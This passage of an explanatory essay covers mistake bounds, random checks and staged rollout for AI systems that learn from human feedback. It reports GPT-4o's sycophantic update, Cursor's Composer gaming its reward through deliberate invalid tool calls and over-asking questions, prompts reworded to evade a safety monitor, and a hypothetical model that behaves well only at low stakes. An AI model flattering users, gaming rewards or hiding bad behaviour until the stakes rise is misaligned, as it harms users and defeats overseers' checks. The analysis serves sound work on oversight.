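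If the learner doesn't know the distribution, the guarantee is much weaker. For any α from 0 to 1, Blanchard and colleagues' algorithm can keep mistakes to order T^α and wrongful abstentions to order v·T^(1−α), provided the adversary fixes its tasks in advance. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proved that, for some adversary, every learner must make at least T^α mistakes or T^(1−α) wrongful abstentions, up to constants. With a million rounds, v = 1 and α = 1/2, the algorithm's guarantee is about 1,000 mistakes and 1,000 wrongful abstentions.

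In practice, abstaining usually means passing the task to a person. Abstaining on an inserted task carries no penalty in the model, and the adversary can insert any number of them, so these theorems limit the errors but not the person's workload.

#### Asking for comparisons only when the models disagree

*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan et al., 2023) applies the idea of agreement to noisy comparisons. Its learner, AURORA, keeps every preference model that fits the past answers well enough, because a single answer that contradicts a model may be noise. In each round, it finds the best option under each remaining model. If the same option is best under all of them, AURORA takes it without asking the human. Otherwise, it asks the human to compare two of the options that are best under at least one model.

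The bounds hold with high probability, even if an adversary chooses the tasks. They depend on the gap Δ by which the best option beats every other one in every task, and on the *eluder dimension* D. This is the length of the longest sequence of tasks in which the answers to earlier tasks never settle the next one. For linear preferences it is about d. Leaving out logarithms and the number of options, regret is at most the smaller of √T and D/Δ, and the number of comparisons is at most the smaller of T and D²/Δ². For a million rounds and D = 10:

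| Smallest gap Δ | Regret | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.03 | 333 | 111,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The human answers in one round out of 100 if one option is clearly best, but the bound allows a question in every round if the flights differ by very little. The full bound on comparisons also contains the cube of the number of options, which is 27 for three flights. Sekhari and colleagues proved that narrow gaps can force a learner with the best possible worst-case regret to ask in a constant share of rounds. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) proved for a related problem that a learner can't avoid the dependence on the eluder dimension either.

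AURORA queries the human about near-ties because it has no tolerance. A rule with a tolerance ε, like the certificate above, could skip questions whose answers hardly matter.

Noise in the human's answers can reduce the number of questions the AI needs to ask. An error-free refusal of one of the 1,024 packages shows only that the package is worth less than its price. If the human errs according to the Bradley–Terry model, the AI can also learn how much less from the share of refusals. Repeated answers about ten suitable packages then determine the value of all the others.

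### Checking at random

A supervisor can also check a random share of the learner's actions, regardless of what the learner is unsure about. Christiano calculated that if the learner gets feedback on 1% of its decisions, each mistake in the theorem's sense corresponds on average to 100 bad decisions, 99 of them unnoticed. A bound of ten mistakes therefore allows up to 1,000 bad decisions on average.

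Suppose the learner updates only after a checked mistake. The theorem then limits the number of checked mistakes to M, because the other rounds don't change the learner. If the supervisor checks each action with probability q, it takes 1/q mistakes on average until a check catches one. The expected total number of mistakes, checked or not, is therefore at most M/q. This bound holds even if an adversary chooses the tasks, provided that nobody can predict which actions the supervisor will check.

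With M = 80 and 100,000 tasks, checking 10% of them takes 10,000 checks and allows 800 mistakes on average. Checking 1% takes 1,000 checks and allows 8,000 mistakes on average. For a fixed number of tasks, halving the number of checks doubles the number of mistakes allowed.

Random checks are weakest against errors that occur only in one rare case. Christiano gives the example of an AI that reports whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To test the answer, someone asks the AI the same question about each half of the range and checks that the three answers agree. They then pick one half at random, split it again, and continue down to a single number, which they check by hand. Suppose the AI gives consistent answers but counts 1 as prime. Its answer for the whole range is wrong, but the test reaches the number 1 only about once in 8,000 runs. Christiano concludes that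 supervisors need a way to direct attention to the cases most likely to be surprising.

Disagreement among candidates helps identify tasks that need no human check only if the list of candidates is good. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) makes no assumption about how the correct answers arise, and it allows an adversarial sequence of tasks as long as the sequence is fixed in advance. In each round, the learner either outputs a set of possible labels or asks for the true label, and it never finds out whether a set it output contained the true label. It asks at random with probability T^(−1/3), where T is the number of rounds, so over a million rounds it asks 1% of the time. With 32 possible settings for the size of the sets, the share of rounds in which it outputs a set containing the true label is then, on average, at most 4.7 percentage points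 below the chosen target. Skalse and colleagues also proved that choosing *when* to ask can't improve on a fixed random rate in this setting. Selective questions therefore reduce the number of human checks only under further assumptions, such as realizability.

One test used the method as a safety monitor that sorts prompts to a language model into 14 categories, one of them safe. The underlying classifier was trained only on plainly worded prompts. It was 79% accurate on such prompts and 59% accurate on 6,404 prompts reworded to evade detection. With a coverage target of 75% and 64 settings, the learner asked about roughly 5% of the reworded prompts. Its sets of possible categories averaged three categories each and contained the true one 72% of the time. The theorem guarantees only 48% coverage for a stream this short.

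### If the tasks are independent

If tasks come independently from one fixed distribution, a bound of M mistakes can be turned into a bound on the expected error rate, a method called *online-to-batch conversion*. The learner works through T tasks under supervision, and the supervisor saves a copy of it before each one. The copy saved before round t has not seen task t, so its chance of an error on a fresh task is the same as its chance of an error in round t. The learner makes at most M mistakes over the T rounds, so if the supervisor picks one of the copies at random and freezes it, its expected error rate is at most M/T. For M = 80 and T = 100,000, that is 0.08%.

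With random checks, the expected number of mistakes rises to M/q, so the error rate becomes M/(qT), which is M divided by the expected number of checks, qT. With 1,000 checks, the rate is 8%, whether the system did 1,000 tasks or a million.

The same conversion works for losses. Dewasurendra showed that after m demonstrations on independent tasks, his multiscale method has an average loss of order (d + log(1/δ))/m on a new task, with probability at least 1 − δ.

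Testing can also bound a frozen system's error rate. If the true error rate is p, the system passes n independent checks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 20 ≈ 3. So after n checks without an error, the error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the *rule of three*. Supporting a rate below 1% therefore takes 300 checks without an error, and supporting a rate below one in a million takes three million.

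The rule of three needs no theory of preferences, so it applies even to a neural network with billions of weights, for which the mistake bounds were useless. It also needs fewer checks where those bounds do work. With M = 80, the conversion needs 8,000 checks to guarantee an expected error rate of 1%, whereas the rule of three needs 300 if none of them reveals an error.

But the test works only if the supervisor notices every error. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. They also have to decide on the test in advance and not repeat it until it succeeds. A version with an error rate of 1% passes 300 checks about 5% of the time, so if a developer tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The system also has to stay frozen, because the result applies only to the version tested.

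Both calculations fail as soon as the tasks change. Suppose an assistant has made 1,000 domestic bookings without an error, which puts its error rate below 0.3%. Then the traveller's new job requires a long-haul flight for one trip in ten, and the assistant books all of those wrong. Its error rate is now at least 10%, more than thirty times the limit. Stopping the checks can also change the tasks, since people tend to give harder tasks to a system they trust. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the same danger for trained models, which may do well on their training loss and still act unsafely when the inputs shift.

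An agreement certificate doesn't depend on how often each kind of task comes up. If the right choice of long-haul flight depends on a weight that earlier choices left open, the candidates disagree and the assistant asks. If it depends on a feature missing from the list, the candidates may all agree on the wrong flight, and the assistant books it without asking. Then only a person who looks at the booking can notice the error. If they check 1% of bookings, they will catch the first error after about 100 bad long-haul flights.

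## Using the bounds in rollout decisions

Companies often release an AI system in stages. The system first serves a few users or handles minor tasks, and it gets more freedom if it does well. A mistake bound seems well suited to planning these stages. A company can multiply the maximum number of mistakes by the harm of one mistake and compare the result with a *harm budget*, the most harm it is willing to accept while the system learns.

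For example, a travel assistant with 100 weights and a tolerance of ε = 0.1 makes at most 804 ε-mistakes if it acts on the exact centroid. If no mistake can cost more than $100, these mistakes cost at most about $80,000 in total, whatever order the trips come in. With a budget of $100,000, the company could go ahead.

The $100 limit has to come from outside the learner, because the theorem limits how many mistakes it makes, not how much each one costs. For bookings, a card limit or refundable fares would work. But a spending limit can't prevent every harm, since a $15 meal can set off a fatal allergic reaction. To avoid errors like that, the assistant has to ask before it acts.

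The calculation also leaves out losses too small to count as mistakes. Suppose harm is proportional to lost utility, and the largest possible loss, 2 on the utility scale, corresponds to $100. The tolerance of 0.1 is then worth $5. An assistant that loses $4.99 on each of 100,000 bookings makes no ε-mistakes but costs the traveller $499,000. If the traveller shows their own choice for every trip, Gupta and colleagues' bound on total loss, which includes small losses, caps the cost at $63,750 on the same scale.

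### What the first stage leaves over

Suppose the company plans two stages, with a limit of $100 per mistake in the first and $1,000 in the second. Because the bound doesn't restrict when mistakes happen, all 804 could fall in the second stage and cost $804,000. The first stage lowers this worst-case cost only to the extent that it shrinks the candidate set.

Suppose the first stage consists of domestic trips, where the options differ in only 20 of the 100 features. With ε = 0.1, each weight adds about eight mistakes to the cap, so the first stage can produce at most 160 mistakes, costing $16,000. The other 80 weights remain as uncertain as before. They could still lead to as many as 643 mistakes, all at the higher price.

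| Known after the first stage | Mistakes still possible | Cost at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 804 | $804,000 |
| 20 weights as exactly as the proof can use, 80 not at all | 643 | $643,000 |
| All 100 weights to within 0.1 | 302 | $302,000 |
| All 100 weights to within 0.05 | 0 | $0 |

The first three rows come from the volume of the candidate set. The last row comes from the earlier result that no ε-mistake is possible when the weights are within ε/2 of the truth. The volume formula alone would allow 151 mistakes in that row, so the company should check the range of each weight as well as the volume.

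The company can therefore set the limit per mistake for a new stage by dividing the remaining budget by the number of mistakes still possible. If the first stage used its full $16,000, the remaining $84,000 would allow a limit of $130 per mistake in the second stage, far below the planned $1,000. To keep the $1,000 limit, the company could leave at most ten weights unexplored, and it would need to have determined the other 90.

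The true number of mistakes will probably be much lower than 643, though it averages at least 40 when tastes are unpredictable, by the earlier coin-toss argument.

### What a stage has to contain

A useful first stage needs tasks whose options differ on every feature that will matter later, and in enough combinations. If every direct flight in the first stage costs $50 more than the alternative, the traveller's choices show whether a direct flight is worth $50 to them, but not whether it is worth $200. As with Amin and colleagues' fixed menu, the spread must not be zero, but here it is measured across all the tasks in the stage together.

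The differences also have to be large enough. Suppose flights in the first stage differ in comfort by at most 0.1, and the assistant's weight on comfort is wrong by 0.8. The error causes a loss of at most 0.08 per trip, which is below the tolerance, so nobody corrects it. If flights in the second stage differ in comfort by 1, the loss from the same error can reach 0.8. In general, a weight error of ε/s can go uncorrected when differences are of size s, and it can cause a loss of up to εS/s if differences in the next stage are of size S.

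So a company that lowers the stakes by offering only minor choices learns little about the major ones. It is better to keep the full range of tasks and make the errors reversible. In *shadow mode*, for instance, the assistant proposes a booking, but the traveller makes their own. The assistant's mistakes then do no harm and it still learns from each of them, though the traveller has to spend time booking.

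Finally, each feature has to appear in the tasks. If every one of 100 features appears in at least a fraction p of tasks, then about 7.6/p tasks are enough to see them all with 95% probability. That is 760 tasks for p = 1% and 7,600 for p = 0.1%. More will usually be needed, because seeing a feature once is rarely enough to determine its weight. Testers can save time by deliberately choosing tasks with rare features, but only for features they have thought of.

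### ChatGPT's flattering update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company put an update to GPT-4o through several rounds of testing, released it to all ChatGPT users in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

OpenAI trains its models with a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and the training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

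The offline tests, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and the release process had no test for it. OpenAI chose to rely on the offline and A/B results over the testers' impressions.

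The release began on Thursday, April 24 and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update passed the A/B test, which was a first stage. It would probably have passed a larger trial too, because the test measured much the same thing that the new training signal rewarded, which was whether users liked the answers. The decision to open the next stage needs evidence from a source other than the training signal, in this case the expert testers.

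OpenAI has since said it will treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a new version first.

### Code editors that retrain within hours

Cursor, a code editor, updates its models far more often. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company retrains the model on which suggestions users accept and reject. Releasing a new version and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

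In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average. The model therefore maximizes its average reward by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Under this rule, users may reject three out of four borderline suggestions, which is fine because a rejected suggestion distracts them only for a moment.

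The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that they can release a new version every five hours, after automatic tests for regressions. In A/B tests, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

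They also report two failures. At first, Cursor discarded all training examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed terminal command. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. The guarantee for random checks does not hold here, because the model's own output determined whether a failure counted. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

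In the other case, the model started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. It asked too often because the reward didn't penalize it for asking or for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so every such failure works like a bug report. That is plausible for code, which either runs or doesn't. It was much less true of GPT-4o, whose flattery some users rewarded. Even for code, whether users accept a suggestion is an imperfect measure of its quality. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says the original version of its Copilot assistant aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much of the accepted text stays in the code.

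### Checking the assumptions

A company that wants to rely on a mistake bound should check what the bound assumes. Some of this is easy to test.

To find out whether preferences are fixed, the company can ask people to repeat old choices. Some answers will change by chance, so it should repeat one set after a day and another after six months. If 8% of answers change within a day and 20% within six months, preferences have probably drifted. A comparison group that doesn't use the system would help show whether the system caused the drift. People may also start using the system for new tasks, even if their preferences stay the same. OpenAI noticed that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. New tasks don't invalidate the theorem, but they may involve features that the model of preferences lacks.

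A company can test for violations of realizability, but no test can conclusively confirm that it holds. For linear preferences, a linear program can determine whether any utility vector fits all the choices so far. With few choices, almost anything fits. By a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965, purely random answers to 200 two-way choices have a 50% chance of fitting some vector of 100 weights. With 300 choices, the chance is less than one in ten million. The test therefore means little until there are well over two choices per weight, and it is useless for a neural reward model with billions of weights. A contradiction may just come from a mistaken answer, so the company should ask the conflicting questions again.

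Testers can measure how many mistakes people notice by planting some. If travellers object to 45 out of 50 deliberately poor proposals, there are about 1.1 real mistakes for each one they report, and the cap on mistakes rises by the same factor. Testers should plant several kinds of error, because people may notice most errors on average but never notice one kind, and the bound guarantees nothing for that kind. In ChatGPT's A/B test, testers could have planted flattering answers to see whether users marked them down. If users prefer the planted error, training on more of their feedback makes the system worse.

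The developers can check the code to see whether the product runs the algorithm in the theorem. Neither ChatGPT nor Cursor does, since both use reinforcement learning on large neural networks, for which nobody has a useful mistake bound. GitHub Copilot once had a component closer to the theory. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Parth Thakkar, who found that a simple formula with 11 inputs decided whether Copilot showed a suggestion. But whether a programmer accepts a suggestion is partly chance, so even that filter would have had no finite cap on its mistakes.

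Delays between updates also weaken the bound. Tab uses the same version of the model for an hour and a half, or about 25 million requests, and that version can repeat one error in all of them. When a learner updates in batches, the theorem limits only the number of batches that contain a mistake. Even if Tab were a linear learner with a cap of 804 such batches, every suggestion could be wrong for 804 × 1.5 hours, or about 50 days.

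Each bound also applies to only one person. About 500 million people a week used ChatGPT at the time of the April update, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* concedes that a single default can't capture every preference. If all users share one utility vector, realizability fails when two of them clearly prefer different options in the same task. If each user has a separate learner, the bounds add up across users. A million travellers with 100 weights each could face 804 million mistakes in total, or about $80 billion at $100 per mistake. To measure how much accuracy is lost by sharing a vector, a company can fit one vector to all users and a separate one to each user, then compare how well they predict new choices.

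### What regulators require

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules on this. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists hiring, education, biometrics, migration and access to essential services among the fields covered, and AI in certain regulated products is also high-risk. A travel assistant or a code editor normally would not be.

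Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them during use, including by overriding an output or stopping the system. Article 15, as quoted in *AI Act Documents*, requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Retraining a system on users' reactions to its answers creates this kind of feedback loop.

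Neither article applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union postponed both to December 2, 2027 for systems in the listed fields and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

Developers must also monitor high-risk systems after release. *Recital 155*, on the European Commission's website, gives systems that keep learning as one reason. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such laws, lists August 2, 2026 as the start of the monitoring duty for AI in certain regulated products. But the EU has postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it isn't clear what the duty covers in the meantime. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring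 plans.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application for a significant change to a medical device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out an alternative for devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes its planned changes in advance, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

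In the December 2024 text of this guidance, which is not binding, FDA suggests that devices that update themselves automatically have guardrails defining the range of permitted updates. The manufacturer should set acceptance criteria and statistical tests beforehand. If a change fails them, the manufacturer should record the failure and not make the change. It should also compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. The comparison with the original matters for devices that change often. If the criteria allow each update to be one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points without any of them failing.

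Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, has gone through such an update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. Change-control plans work best for single, planned updates to a fixed model like this one, rather than for devices that learn from every patient. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, which discusses similar plans for Europe, notes that they cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee, and that the cost of reassessment often leads manufacturers to sell models that don't learn after release.

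None of these rules uses a worst-case bound. The EU asks developers to reduce certain risks "as far as possible" but sets no numerical limit. The FDA relies on statistical tests with data from representative patients. One of its guiding principles for change-control plans, "Focused and Bounded", limits which changes a plan may include, not how many errors may follow. The next set of rules is still undecided. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

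### Bounds for design, statistics for release

Christiano gives the best argument for using the bounds. Since nobody can predict when a learning system will make errors, he sees three options: give up on supervised learning, understand it much better than anyone does now, or build systems that can withstand a small number of errors at the worst possible moments. He considers the third the least demanding. It also protects against problems nobody has thought of, because the analysis doesn't depend on why an error happens.

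In one of his examples, which is directly relevant to staged rollout, training might select a model that behaves well while the stakes are low and differently once they are high. No amount of monitoring during the low-stakes stages would then reveal the problem. A mistake bound still limits the damage if the company keeps correcting the system after release and the learner's candidates include a well-behaved model with a reasonable starting weight. Nobody can yet guarantee the second condition for large models.

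The bounds can guide design even if the numbers are far too pessimistic. They support using few adjustable weights, running realistic trials with reversible consequences, and continuing to collect feedback after the trial. A manufacturer could apply this within the FDA's guardrails by keeping most of a device fixed and letting it adjust only a few settings for each patient.

Statistical monitoring is much better suited than worst-case bounds to deciding whether to release a particular version. It works for any model and measures what the system actually does. Checking about 1,200 tasks gives a 90% chance of detecting that a system's error rate has doubled from 1% to 2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Tab gets that many requests in under a third of a second. Monitoring after release also revealed GPT-4o's sycophancy and Composer's reluctance to edit, without relying on any theorem about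 mistakes.

The main weakness of a user trial is that it detects only what somebody has decided to measure. Adding users to the GPT-4o trial would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked the flattery.

Monitoring also needs a lot of data, which a system that learns one person's preferences may never have. A traveller who takes 20 trips a year without a bad booking can conclude only that the assistant's error rate is probably below about 14%, and only if next year's trips are similar. For the traveller with three weights, the centroid bound allows 31 bad bookings, so every trip could go wrong for a year and a half. The bound is a terrible forecast, but if its assumptions hold, a limit of $100 per booking ensures that the assistant's mistakes never cost the traveller more than $3,100.
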